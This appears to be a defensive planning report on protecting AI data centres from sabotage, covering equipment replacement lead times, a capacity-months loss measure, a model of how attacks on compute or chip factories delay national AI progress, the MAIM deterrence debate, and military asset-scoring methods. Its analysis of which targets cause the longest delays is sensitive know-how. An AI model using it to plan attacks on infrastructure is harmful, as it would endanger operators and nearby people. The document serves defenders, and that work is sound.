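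A defender could easily leave switchgear off the list because it gets less attention than transformers. Its high-voltage circuit breakers had a lead time of 125 weeks in the second half of 2025, up from 77 in 2023, according to Balaraman. That is nearly as long as the lead time for a transformer, and Wood Mackenzie expects shortages of breakers and switchgear to become worse than those of transformers. A site with a spare transformer but no spare breaker could still be without power for more than two years.

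Gas turbines matter only at sites with their own power plants, but they take the longest to replace. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* describes a report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory and its partners, which found that some large turbines take more than five years. Smaller ones take 18 to 36 months, so an owner in a hurry might replace one large turbine with several small ones. In July 2026 the manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

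Wood Mackenzie expected turbine lead times to start falling by 2027 as new factories open. But Penrod (2026), in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, reports that the manufacturer Siemens Energy thinks high demand could continue for another nine years. Until lead times fall, five years is the safer assumption for replacing a turbine.

Generating power on site protects a site against the loss of a distant power line, but doesn't make it quicker to rebuild. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* found that off-grid sites need many of the same scarce parts as grid-connected ones, and that the supply of generating equipment is generally more vulnerable than the supply of transmission equipment.

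### Generators, cooling and the building

RAND's inventory of what powers an AI site lists 220 components, including 44 for backup power and several for cooling, but no lead times. Waits for backup generators, chillers and liquid-cooling units vary with the size and model, so the defender's best source is a written quotation from each supplier, renewed every few months. Generators and chillers are fairly standard, and companies rent out mobile ones. It is harder to find substitutes for the units that circulate coolant to the racks, because their flow and fittings have to match the chips they cool.

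*The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the building takes roughly two years to construct. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data centre needs about 2,700 tons of copper and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel. A drone rarely destroys the whole building, so two years is closer to an upper limit than to a typical repair time.

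Rebuilding on the same site has a large advantage because the power lines are already there. A developer that moves to a new site may have to wait for a grid connection as well as for equipment. The wait for a connection varies so much between grids that only the local operator can give a usable estimate.

### Weights, data, methods and people

An owner with a safe copy of its model weights can replace them faster than anything else on the list. A five-terabyte file takes a little over an hour to transfer at ten gigabits a second. Without a copy, the owner has to retrain the model, which requires a working cluster. If an attack destroyed both the last copy and the power transformer at the only training site, retraining could not begin for 30 months.

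Training data is bulkier but, in principle, just as easy to copy. Collecting it again is harder than it looks, because websites change or block collectors, licences expire, and people's ratings of a model's answers can't be gathered again in the same form.

Unpublished methods exist partly in files, such as code, settings and records of failed experiments, and partly in what staff remember. A developer only needs to copy the files. The Pentagon's rule about untested substitutes applies here too, so the developer could test how much of the method the files leave out by asking a team that did not work on the last model to repeat a small part of its training using only those files.

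There is no published lead time for replacing skilled people, but losing them can affect a country for years. The Council on Foreign Relations lists the departure of engineers since 2022 and the lack of advanced chips as reasons Russian AI has fallen behind. How long it takes to replace an engineer depends mostly on how many colleagues already know the same work, so the list should include roles that only one or two people can fill.

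The table brings these figures together. The entries on substitutes and stocks are partly inferences from how each asset works.

| Asset | Replacement time | Can the owner copy or stock it? | Substitute | Who else is queuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 3–9 months to deliver, about 1 to install; possibly never under export controls | Stock, at great expense | Rented compute, other makers' chips | Cloud companies, developers, states |
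| High-bandwidth memory | Included in the chip; Samsung's HBM4 is taken until 2028 | No, it comes inside the chip | None for an existing chip design | Chip designers |
| Advanced packaging | Included in the chip; up to 8 months for new machines | No, it is a factory service | Few other suppliers | Chip designers, above all Nvidia |
| Large transformers | 2–4 years | Stock | Sometimes a refurbished unit | Electricity companies, power plants, data centres |
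| Switchgear | About 29 months for high-voltage breakers | Stock | Sometimes a refurbished unit | The same buyers as for transformers |
| Gas turbines | Over 5 years for some large ones, 18–36 months for small ones | Stock, at great expense | Grid power, several smaller turbines | Electricity companies, industry, data centres |
| Backup generators | Supplier's quotation | Stock | Rented generators | Data centres, hospitals, factories |
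| Chillers and liquid-cooling units | Supplier's quotation | Stock | Rented chillers; little for liquid cooling | Mostly other data centres |
| Building | About 2 years if destroyed | No | Space in another data centre | Other builders |
| Grid connection | At least as long as the transformer and breakers; longer at a new site | No | On-site power | Every large new user of electricity |
| Model weights | About an hour with a copy; a new training run without one | Copy | An older or openly published model | Nobody |
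| Training data | Hours to days with a copy; some of it never without one | Copy | Newly collected data | Nobody |
| Unpublished methods | Days if written down; unknown if not | Copy what is written down | Published methods | Nobody |
| Key staff | Depends on how many others know the work | Train deputies | Former staff, contractors | Rival developers |

### What "irreplaceable" means

An asset is irreplaceable if no copy of it survives, nothing else can do its job, or a replacement would arrive too late to matter. People often use the word to mean expensive, but this definition is more useful to a defender because it describes what happens after the loss.

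Information is vulnerable when there is no second copy, as it was for Amazon customers who had stored data only at the damaged sites in the Gulf. For a frontier developer, the most likely examples are a checkpoint that nobody has yet copied off the site and a training method that only one engineer knows and has never written down. Finished weights are vulnerable in this way only if the owner has been careless or has kept a single copy to make theft harder.

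Fewer assets have no substitute at all. A state under export controls has no substitute for advanced chips, while a buyer in the United States can rent some or switch to another maker. The same chip can therefore be irreplaceable in one country but take nine months to replace in another. A few staff may have no substitute anywhere.

Whether an asset can be replaced in time depends on the function it serves. Suppose a developer has to finish its next model within 12 months of an attack. A transformer that takes 30 months to replace is then irreplaceable, and so are large turbines, high-voltage breakers and the building. Chips that take nine months to deliver and one to install arrive in time, but leave only two months for training. If the developer only wants to be able to rebuild within four years, all of these except the largest turbines are replaceable. An inventory that marks an asset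 as irreplaceable should therefore also name the function and the deadline.

Some assets are much easier to take off this list than others. Copying a checkpoint to another site takes hours, and a rehearsal can make an untested backup dependable within weeks. A defender should do these things before it spends anything on fortification. The remaining assets are mostly heavy electrical equipment, along with chips for defenders who can't buy more. For these, the choice is between protecting what exists and buying spares in advance.

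### Measuring a loss in capacity-months

To compare the loss of a large site for a short time with the loss of a small one for years, a planner needs a single measure. Capacity-months lost is the percentage of total compute that an attack puts out of use, multiplied by the number of months it stays out. If the large site holds 40% of the developer's compute and its main transformer takes 30 months to replace, the loss is

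40 × 30 = 1,200 capacity-months

If an attack destroys only the chips at that site, and new ones are running after 10 months, the loss is 40 × 10, or 400. On this measure, losing the chips does a third as much damage as losing the transformer. A software attack that stops every site for three days causes a loss of 100 × 0.1, or 10.

By the same arithmetic, a spare transformer that takes two months to install would cut the loss from 1,200 to 80. If the owner instead found a refurbished unit that restored half the site after 10 months, the loss would be 40 × 10 for the first 10 months and 20 × 20 for the remaining 20, or 800 in all. Moving the idle chips to another site with spare power would also reduce the loss, if such a site exists.

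Losses with the same total can have very different effects. Losing all compute for 12 months also comes to 1,200 capacity-months, but it would end the hospital service, which losing the large site would not affect. A planner should therefore check each case against the standard for the function as well as the total. The measure also counts only compute. If a fire destroyed the only copy of the weights but left every chip running, the loss would be zero capacity-months.

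## How far a partial loss would set back AI development

Capacity-months measure how much of today's compute an attack puts out of use. A state racing a rival also wants to know how long the attack would delay its next generation of models, and capacity-months can be a poor guide to that delay. A country that is adding chips fast enough can lose most of its data centres and be almost back on schedule within three years, while one that loses its supply of new chips falls further behind every year.

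### The claim that AI projects invite sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its owner could invent weapons no one else could match, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. The three called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return.

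The claim depends on AI projects being easier to attack than to defend. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives several reasons to think they are. A frontier project needs billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that the owner can't easily put them underground. Information security at most developers is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer would need a long time to fix all this and would lose ground to its competitors.

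Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM is both a prediction that states will sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence and a recommendation that they keep their projects open to sabotage. The reason for the recommendation is that a slow joint advance under that threat would be safer than a race.

A defender deciding what to protect needs to know how far sabotage could set back its project. If sabotage could stop the project for good, a frightened rival would have a strong reason to try it, and the defender would need nearly perfect protection. If it would gain the rival only a year or two, the rival would have less reason to try, and the defender could spend more on recovering quickly.

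### How much time an attack on compute would gain

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long an attack would delay the United States or China in reaching a set target, such as the compute needed to train a superintelligent model. The target is measured in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If a new algorithm needs half as many calculations to reach the same performance, effective compute doubles.

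The modeller estimated the number of chips by combining a forecast of world growth with Epoch AI's data on large data centres. China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming the United States partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. A separate forecast links compute to how fast algorithms improve, since researchers need chips to run experiments. The modeller then varied the share of compute destroyed, whether the attack continued, whether it also hit chip production, and whether the defender pooled its remaining compute.

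Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute made very little difference to when it reached the target, because the country adds more new compute each year than it did the year before. The chips in use on the day of the attack soon become a small part of the total.

A hypothetical country has 100 units of compute and plans to double the total every year. One attack would destroy 90% of the chips in use without affecting the supply of new ones. Another would cut only that supply, by 90% for three years.

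| Years after the attack | Planned compute | After losing 90% of existing chips | After losing 90% of new chips | After losing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 130 | 40 |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 170 | 80 |

The two attacks have done equal damage by the end of the first year. By the end of the third, the country that lost its existing chips has 710 units and is about two months behind its plan, while the country that lost its supply has 170 and is more than two years behind. A planner who looked only at compute in use on the day of the attack would have counted the attack on supply as no loss.

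The 2026 model gives a similar result. The longest delay from attacking production alone was nearly ten times the longest from attacking data centres alone. By the modeller's count, no more than ten factories make and package leading chips. Destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years, even if the factories that make memory and chipmaking machines survived.

An attack on chip production does the most harm early, while most of the chips that a project will need don't yet exist. Once the defender has installed them, the attacker has to target the data centres instead. But an early attack is the hardest for a government to justify, because there is less evidence that the rival's AI is dangerous.

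Attacking data centres and production together didn't lengthen the maximum delay much, but it kept the delay long for later attacks. In the most damaging case, the attacker destroyed 90% of existing compute and then 90% of whatever the defender added each month. This campaign would also be the hardest to carry out, since the attacker would have to keep hitting a nuclear-armed country's territory for as long as it wanted the delay to last.

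Overall, the modeller suggests treating physical attacks on compute as a delay of roughly one to five years. No attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a cruder estimate, that having ten times as much compute as a rival is worth a lead of about one to two years. By that rule, a country stuck at a tenth of its planned compute, as in the last column of the table, would be about one to two years late.

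How much a one-year delay matters depends on how close the rival is. Critics of Hendrycks and Khoja say the United States and China are only months apart in AI. If they are right, a one-year delay could change which country is ahead, but it would hardly matter to a country with a five-year lead.

### Pooling what survives

The defender can shorten the delay by giving the surviving chips to a single project. In the model, the leading developer receives 90% of the country's remaining compute and 90% of any compute added later. It also stops serving customers, which would otherwise take up 37% of its own compute, and uses all its chips for AI research.

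Suppose the leading developer has 30 of a country's 100 units of compute, and an attack destroys half of everybody's. The developer is left with 15. If the government then gives it 90% of the 50 units that survive, it has 45, more than before the attack. On these numbers, the developer ends up with more compute than it started with as long as the attack destroys less than two-thirds of the country's total. After a 90% loss it would have 9 units, which is below its original 30 but three times what it would have without the reallocation.

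In the 2026 model, pooling almost cancelled the delay from the combined attack on data centres and production. After an attack on production alone, pooling could leave the leading project with more compute than it would have had without the attack. The modeller's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens Washington into pooling, and so speeds up the project that China wanted to slow.

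The transfer of chips is probably the most optimistic part of the calculation. In the model, this happens in the same month as the attack, which would be very fast for chips that belong to several companies and run different software. Many of the chips would also be far apart, so they would be more useful for running experiments or AI models that do research than for one large training run.

Pooling also takes compute away from everyone else. If a transfer took the chips running the hospital service in the earlier example, the service would stop, just as it would if a drone destroyed them. A pooling plan therefore needs a list of services that keep their chips.

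### Where the model could be wrong

The modeller assumes that the defender keeps spending as planned. But investors and insurers may not want to pay for new data centres after an attack has destroyed the old ones, which would lengthen the delay. If the country in the table lost 90% of its chips and could afford only half of its planned additions, after three years it would be about 14 months behind instead of two months. The modeller thinks a government could well make up the shortfall in funding for something important enough to be worth attacking.

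The growth forecast matters just as much. Existing chips matter little in the table only because the table assumes that compute doubles every year. If compute grew by a quarter a year, then after three years a country that had lost 90% of its chips would still be about two years and nine months behind. Anything that slows data centre construction in peacetime, such as a shortage of electrical transformers, therefore makes the chips already running more valuable.

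The effect of algorithms is harder to judge. The model assumes that they improve quickly, particularly once AI does much of the research, and slower improvement would lengthen the delay. It also assumes that each improvement helps small and large AI systems equally. If the best ideas work only at a large scale, losing compute would do more harm than the model shows. On the other hand, researchers might need fewer chips than the model assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for progress beyond today's frontier. In that case, attacks on data centres would gain even less time.

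The most serious gap for a defender is that the model counts only lost compute. A real attack could also destroy transformers, switchgear and buildings, which take two years or more to replace, or kill people whose knowledge nobody else has. New chips can't make up for lost ones if there is nowhere to plug them in. The model therefore underestimates the delay, possibly by a lot.

The wait for transformers at the destroyed sites matters less if the new chips are going to new sites whose power equipment has already arrived, because the country's total compute could then keep growing in the meantime. The quick recovery in the model therefore depends heavily on data centres that are still under construction, and an attacker that understood this would hit those as well.

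The 90% share of compute destroyed is also an assumption, and a rival may be unable to destroy that much. The modeller expects an attack on this scale to involve several dozen targets, some of which would need to be hit several times. A smaller attack would cause a shorter delay.

Finally, the model covers countries, not individual developers. A developer that loses 90% of its compute may not recover even if the country does. Its customers may leave, its lenders may refuse to finance new chips, and the government may give its surviving chips to a competitor. For the developer with seven sites, losing the large one could be a disaster even if the national delay were only a few weeks.

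### What this means for priorities

These results make chip production a higher priority for a state than any single data centre. A state that makes few of its own chips can't build a shelter over a factory in Taiwan, but it can help pay for factories elsewhere and keep a stock of chips. A developer has less influence over production, but it can order from more than one chipmaker and write software that runs on more than one kind of chip.

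The ability to rebuild comes next. It includes sites under construction, the transformers and breakers waiting to be installed there, and the developer's place in suppliers' queues. A count of working compute leaves all of this out, but after an attack, a half-finished campus whose transformer has already been delivered could restore more capacity in a year than a destroyed campus could.

Plans for pooling rank third in importance but should probably be made first, because they require so few resources. Developers can prepare for a transfer, regardless of who has the authority to order it, by agreeing which project would receive the chips, which services would keep theirs, and how to move weights and software between companies. They should also rehearse the transfer, because under the Pentagon's rule about untested substitutes, a plan that nobody has tried doesn't count as a backup.

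Protecting data centres that are already operating becomes a higher priority as a deadline approaches. A project six months from finishing an important model already has nearly all the chips it will use, and chips made next year will arrive too late to help. Operating data centres are also a higher priority for a developer whose main aim is to keep serving users, since it needs compute every day.

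### Whether the threat of sabotage is credible

All this assumes that a rival would attack to slow AI development. MAIM's supporters hope the threat alone would be enough. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis tests this against seven conditions for successful deterrence. These include a red line (a limit the other side must not cross) that the threatening state can monitor, that state's ability and will to carry out the threat, and a penalty larger than what the other side stands to gain.

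Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a checkpoint saved before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and AI hardware is more varied than those centrifuges and has many operators. In war games, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but Abecassis has not yet seen sabotage halt development on either side. The games are a small sample, but their results are consistent with the quantitative model.

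A delay may not be much of a penalty for a state that expects superintelligence to make it dominant. To deter such a state, a saboteur would have to threaten damage well beyond the AI project, which would bring a much greater risk of war.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack is useful even if it stops nobody. It could steer a developer away from the most dangerous methods, especially letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement. It would also force the developer to spend money on protection instead of research.

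The RAND researchers also thought the threat was not credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The quantitative model's figure is several dozen targets, but hitting even that many would be extremely difficult against a nuclear power. An individual developer is still vulnerable, however, since a few strikes were enough to disrupt Yandex.

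Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is more worried that a state would attack by mistake. Spies can count chips and data centres, but these are poor guides to progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a real advance in algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American rivals. If both sides know that a breakthrough could come quickly and unseen, each has a reason to strike first.

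Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They want states to agree on inspections and to keep telling each other what they would not tolerate. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. Their example is that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the US government has never said exactly what would trigger a military response.

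In its paper, MIRI anticipates part of this answer and argues that it is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections the state making the threat can't tell when to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja's best response is that spying gives a rough initial picture. That may be enough to start talks, but it is weak evidence for launching missiles.

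Using the example of China sabotaging an American project, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, Delaney puts the chance that it would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as predicted.

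For someone protecting a data centre, the relevant figure is higher, at 42%. It counts only the first two steps, because sabotage does its damage whether or not Washington backs down afterwards. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and they cover attacks ranging from hacking and cable cutting to nuclear strikes, with the milder ones much more likely. They are still high enough for a frontier developer to plan for sabotage, starting with attacks such as hacking and cable cutting.

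### Whether protection provokes an attack

If MAIM's supporters are right, protection could be dangerous. They advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, writing that a state that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate gives others "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Rivals might then attack before the hardening was finished.

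Delaney argues that people who prefer MAIM to a race should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should also want developers to stop short of security level 5, the top grade on RAND's five-point scale for protecting model weights, so that rivals can see what they are doing and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. People who prefer the United States to race should instead want hardened data centres, training spread over many sites, and a promise of severe retaliation.

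Protection against theft can have a similar effect. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive. A state that expects to steal the weights has less reason to destroy the data centre. This doesn't justify leaving weights unguarded, because the reduced risk of attack is only speculative. But a developer that has just made its weights much harder to steal should consider whether its data centres have become a more attractive target.

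Mazarr argues that protection makes war less likely. In the Cold War, he writes, peace depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, and MAIM reverses this by making first strikes part of the system. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States hide, disperse, defend and harden its own so that an attack looks pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making American AI more resilient to deter conflict.

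Both sides could be right about different rivals. The fear that protection will provoke an attack applies to a rival that thinks superintelligence is close, expects to suffer from it, and isn't already at war with the defender. The 2026 attacks on data centres came during wars that were already under way, so sheltering a data centre in the Gulf would hardly have given Iran a new reason to attack. For an operator facing a rival already at war, the case for protection is much stronger than the case against it.

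A frontier developer in the United States or China can make an attack less rewarding with a spare transformer, a copy of the weights in another country or a pooling plan, without hiding its work from rivals. A secret training hall deep underground also makes an attack less rewarding, but it looks much more like a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* describes a further risk of secrecy, which is that a rival that knows projects are hidden could guess wrongly where one is, fire missiles at an ordinary data centre and start a nuclear crisis. A developer worried about provocation therefore has good reason to begin with spares and recovery, and the quantitative model also supports this choice.

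A state can also threaten to retaliate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if anyone attacks its AI infrastructure or steals model weights. Most of the detailed plan would be classified, and the public version would be deliberately less specific. Sanctions are a serious threat to China because it trades with the whole world. They would do less to deter a state such as Russia, which is already under Western sanctions. Delaney notes that Russia may also have more reason than China to sabotage a race it can't win.

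## Ranking assets by score, and where scores mislead

An inventory of AI infrastructure can run to hundreds of entries, and a defender has to rank them before spending money on protection. The usual method is to rate each asset on a few qualities and combine the ratings into one score. American military planners have done this for decades, and government auditors have documented what went wrong, so a developer can borrow the planners' formulas and avoid their mistakes.

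### How the scores work

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Mission Assurance Construct Implementation* (2023) gives the Pentagon's current formula:

risk = ∛(criticality × threat × vulnerability)

Each of the three ratings runs from 0.01 to 1.00. Criticality is how badly the mission would suffer if the asset were completely lost. Threat is how likely a particular attack or natural hazard is, and vulnerability is how exposed the asset is to it, given the protection already in place. Taking the cube root doesn't change the order of the assets, but it puts the result back on the same scale as the ratings, so an asset rated 0.9 on all three gets an overall score of 0.9 instead of 0.73.

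According to Marine Corps Logistics Command's *Mission Assurance Overview*, the organisation whose mission depends on an asset rates its criticality, the base where it stands rates the threat, and specialists on the assessment team rate its vulnerability. A developer could have the managers of its training programme rate criticality, its security staff rate threat and an outside engineer rate vulnerability. This would make it harder for one person to push a favourite project up the list.

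Most of the ratings start as words, which assessors convert to numbers. For threats and vulnerabilities, low means up to 0.20, moderate up to 0.49, significant up to 0.79 and high 0.80 or above, and assessors normally choose the middle of the band. A Tier 1 asset (one whose loss would make the mission fail) gets a criticality score of at least 0.85. The Joint Chiefs call the results a starting point and warn that they can give a "false sense of precision".

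The formula doesn't include replacement time. Assessors record it, along with how soon the loss would affect the mission, but an asset that takes a month to replace can get the same score as one that takes three years.

The older handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/12*, does count replacement time. It values an asset by adding four ratings of up to 5 points each: criticality to the military's mission, criticality to the user's own mission, replaceability and relative value, which for some equipment is its price. It rates criticality twice because an asset can be vital to its user but unimportant in a war. The handbook's example is the kitchen equipment in an officers' club. Similarly, chips that serve paying subscribers might rate 5 for a developer and 1 for the state.

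Adding the ratings can mislead because a high rating on one quality makes up for a low rating on another. A cheap asset that nobody can replace (5 for replaceability, 1 for value) gets the same total as an expensive one that the owner could replace within a month (1 and 5). For classified information, the handbook uses only the level of secrecy and none of the four ratings. Under a rule like that, model weights would rank near the top even if the owner had a second copy.

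The Department of the Army's *Risk Analysis for Unclassified Army Resources* (2019) keeps the four ratings, then uses a table to combine the asset's value with the likelihood of an attack. The method covers threats from criminals and terrorists but leaves out spies and saboteurs, because the Army considers planning for the first two sufficient. This makes it a poor fit for a developer facing a hostile state. But its scale for criticality to the user is worth copying. A 3 means that losing the asset would halt operations within a week or cut output by half, whereas in the older handbook it means only a "significant impact".

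### Four assets, with and without replacement time

Suppose a developer wants to keep a training run going at its large site and scores four assets there against a drone attack: the chips, the weights, the cooling plant and the substation. Losing any of them would stop the run, so each gets 0.93 for criticality, about the middle of the Tier 1 range. The chips and the weights are in the same building and get the same ratings on everything else. The cooling plant is outdoors, where it is easier to damage. The substation is just as exposed, but the rival has so far attacked data centres and not the grid, so the developer rates the threat to it as moderate.

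The chips would take 10 months to replace, and the substation, which has no spare, would take 30. The supplier of the cooling plant has quoted five months for a replacement. The developer has a copy of the weights elsewhere and could restore them in three days, or 0.1 months.

| Asset | Criticality | Threat | Vulnerability | Risk score | Months to replace | Three ratings × months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
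| Cooling plant | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Chip hall | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 10 | 5.4 |
| Store of weights | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Substation without a spare | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 30 | 8.8 |

Counting replacement time moves the substation from last, its rank by risk score, to first. The cooling plant drops from first to third, and the model weights drop from joint second to last. Multiplying the replacement time in months by the risk score, rather than by the three ratings, gives the same order.

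With spare equipment that took two months to install, the substation's figure would fall from 8.8 to 0.6 and the chip hall would rank first. The table covers only destruction, so the developer would need a separate table for theft.

### From a critical list to a defended list

A ranking doesn't show how many of the listed assets the defences can cover. American air-defence planners deal with this by keeping two lists, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2012) describes. For the first, the critical asset list, the parts of a joint force put forward the assets they need, and the commander's staff ranks them by criticality, vulnerability and threat. Vulnerability includes how quickly an asset could recover from damage, so replacement time affects the ranking.

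The officer in charge of air defence then assigns the available defences to assets on the critical list, which is usually longer than the defences can cover. The covered assets make up the defended asset list, which goes to the overall commander for approval. The commander also settles the cases where protection falls short.

Both lists change during a campaign. The staff prepares a critical list for each phase, and in the published example seaports head the list in one phase and are missing from it in another. A working group continually reviews the defended list and changes it when a new phase begins, when the force loses defences or runs low on ammunition, or when reinforcements arrive. A developer's list would change in a similar way. The developer might rank the large site first until a training run ends, then rank the sites that serve users first.

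The 2012 edition also grades the defence of each asset from 0 to 4. Level 0 means that the commander accepts the maximum risk and gives the asset no active air defence. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* mentions a new edition from April 2023, so the grades may have changed. Marking an asset 0 is still useful because it shows that somebody considered the asset, whereas one missing from the list may have been forgotten.

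### How the Pentagon's lists went wrong

In March 2009 the Pentagon had about 675 Tier 1 assets, according to *Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Only 29 of them were on the shorter list of defence-critical assets, which matter most to the department as a whole. The auditors had planned to study the electricity supply of a random sample of the 675, but dropped the plan after concluding that the Tier 1 list was neither accurate nor complete.

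The military services and regional commands had barely consulted one another and had been working from different guidance, some of it in draft, with unclear definitions of the tiers. Army officials learned that somebody had nominated an Army-related asset as defence-critical, but didn't know who. The auditors also found duplicates. Officials from the commands replied that these came mostly from different naming habits, and that several commands had listed the same asset when several missions needed it. That is a fair defence of the duplicates, but it doesn't address assets that nobody listed, which could not be among the 29 because those were drawn from the 675.

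Four years later, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found much the same in *Better Procedures and Oversight Needed to Accurately Identify and Prioritize Task Critical Assets* (2013), which covers 11 military organisations. None had identified its critical assets accurately, and seven had not always prioritised them properly. Nine could not show that they had told asset owners what their missions required. The Air Force held back updates until it had checked its whole list, which took a long time. The Navy could not explain how it had chosen its tiers, because staff had left and there were no records.

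The inspector general judged accuracy mainly by whether each organisation had followed the required steps. An organisation can skip a step and still name the right assets, so the audit is stronger evidence of poor procedure than of wrong priorities. The audits also don't show how good today's lists are, because the Department of Defense replaced that procedure in 2018 and since 2022 has aimed to make a final decision on each risk within a year of the site assessment.

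A developer could easily repeat these mistakes. Its chip team, its building managers, its landlord and the local electricity company each know part of what keeps a site running, and none of them has much reason to tell the others. One named person should be responsible for the list and have the authority to demand information for it. The Pentagon's programme office was supposed to make the organisations share what they knew, but the inspector general found that it had not supervised them adequately.

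### Why accurate lists would still mislead

Even with perfect records, the scores would be flawed because they treat threat as a fixed property of each asset. This is reasonable for a storm, whose path doesn't depend on which buildings have been reinforced, but a rival can respond to the protection of one asset by attacking another.

Suppose the developer in the table shelters its cooling plant well enough to cut the plant's vulnerability from 0.90 to 0.10. The plant's risk score falls from 0.91 to 0.44, and the substation's stays at 0.66. But the rival now has more reason to attack the substation. If the threat to the substation rises to 0.90, its score becomes 0.91, the cooling plant's original score. The developer can rescore after every change, but it will always be reacting to the rival's last move. The Joint Chiefs have teams study how an enemy might approach the most important assets,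 which helps, but the formula leaves out the enemy's choice of target. Planners need a method that models that choice before they decide how to divide the protection.

Scores also rate assets one at a time, although they depend on one another. If the developer followed the risk scores and sheltered the cooling plant and then the building with the chips and weights, a single hit on the substation could still stop the site for 30 months. Scores can also underrate assets that back each other up. Two power feeds that run through the same yard each get a low criticality rating because the other could take over, so neither reaches the top of the list, although one attack could destroy both.

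The inspector general's report includes an example from the Pentagon's old manual, in which fighter patrols must operate from 12 sites in North America. One site gets all its fuel from a single depot, which is supplied over a single bridge. A planner who scored only the aircraft and the runway would miss the bridge. Under the current rules, assessors must trace what an asset depends on to at least one step beyond the base. If the depot was outside the base, a team that did the minimum would find it but could miss the bridge. For a data centre, the equivalent might be a distant switching station or the only contractor able to repair its chillers.

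The arithmetic is doubtful too. Ratings such as low, moderate and high are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distance between ratings. Multiplying them treats those distances as real quantities. For example, suppose two assets are equally critical, but one has a high threat and low vulnerability while the other is moderate on both. With a number from the middle of each band, the first gets 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 and the second 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12, so the second ranks higher. If the assessor instead uses 0.20 for the low rating, which is still low on the official scale, the first gets 0.18 and ranks higher, even though neither asset's ratings have changed.

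Better numbers would remove part of this problem. If threat were the probability of attack, vulnerability the chance that the attack succeeds, and criticality the share of the mission lost, their product would be the expected loss. But the final score is the cube root of that product, so an asset scoring 0.8 would look twice as risky as one scoring 0.4 even though its expected loss would be eight times as large.

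### What scoring is good for

Scores are still useful for narrowing down an inventory. Very few of its hundreds of entries need detailed analysis, and even rough ratings will separate a main transformer from a spare pump. But it is a mistake to allocate money based on small differences between the top scores. The Joint Chiefs tell assessors to avoid fine numerical distinctions when rating subjective observations. A developer could go further and treat all assets in the top band as equal until it has studied how they depend on one another.

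Before applying a score cutoff, the developer should add anything that takes more than a year to replace to the protection list, whatever its score. In the table, a cutoff of 0.80 would have removed the substation. The developer should also score parts that fail together as one asset, so two feeds through the same yard get a single entry.

Scoring also leaves a record that people can dispute. If a security manager rates the threat to a substation at 0.35 and an engineer thinks it should be 0.90, they can discuss that one number instead of the whole plan. The record should list each rating separately, with its date, the reason for it and the name of the person who chose it, and should give the replacement time in months. The Navy staff who could not explain their tiers in 2013 had inherited a list that lacked most of this information.

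## Allocating protection against an attacker who chooses the weak point

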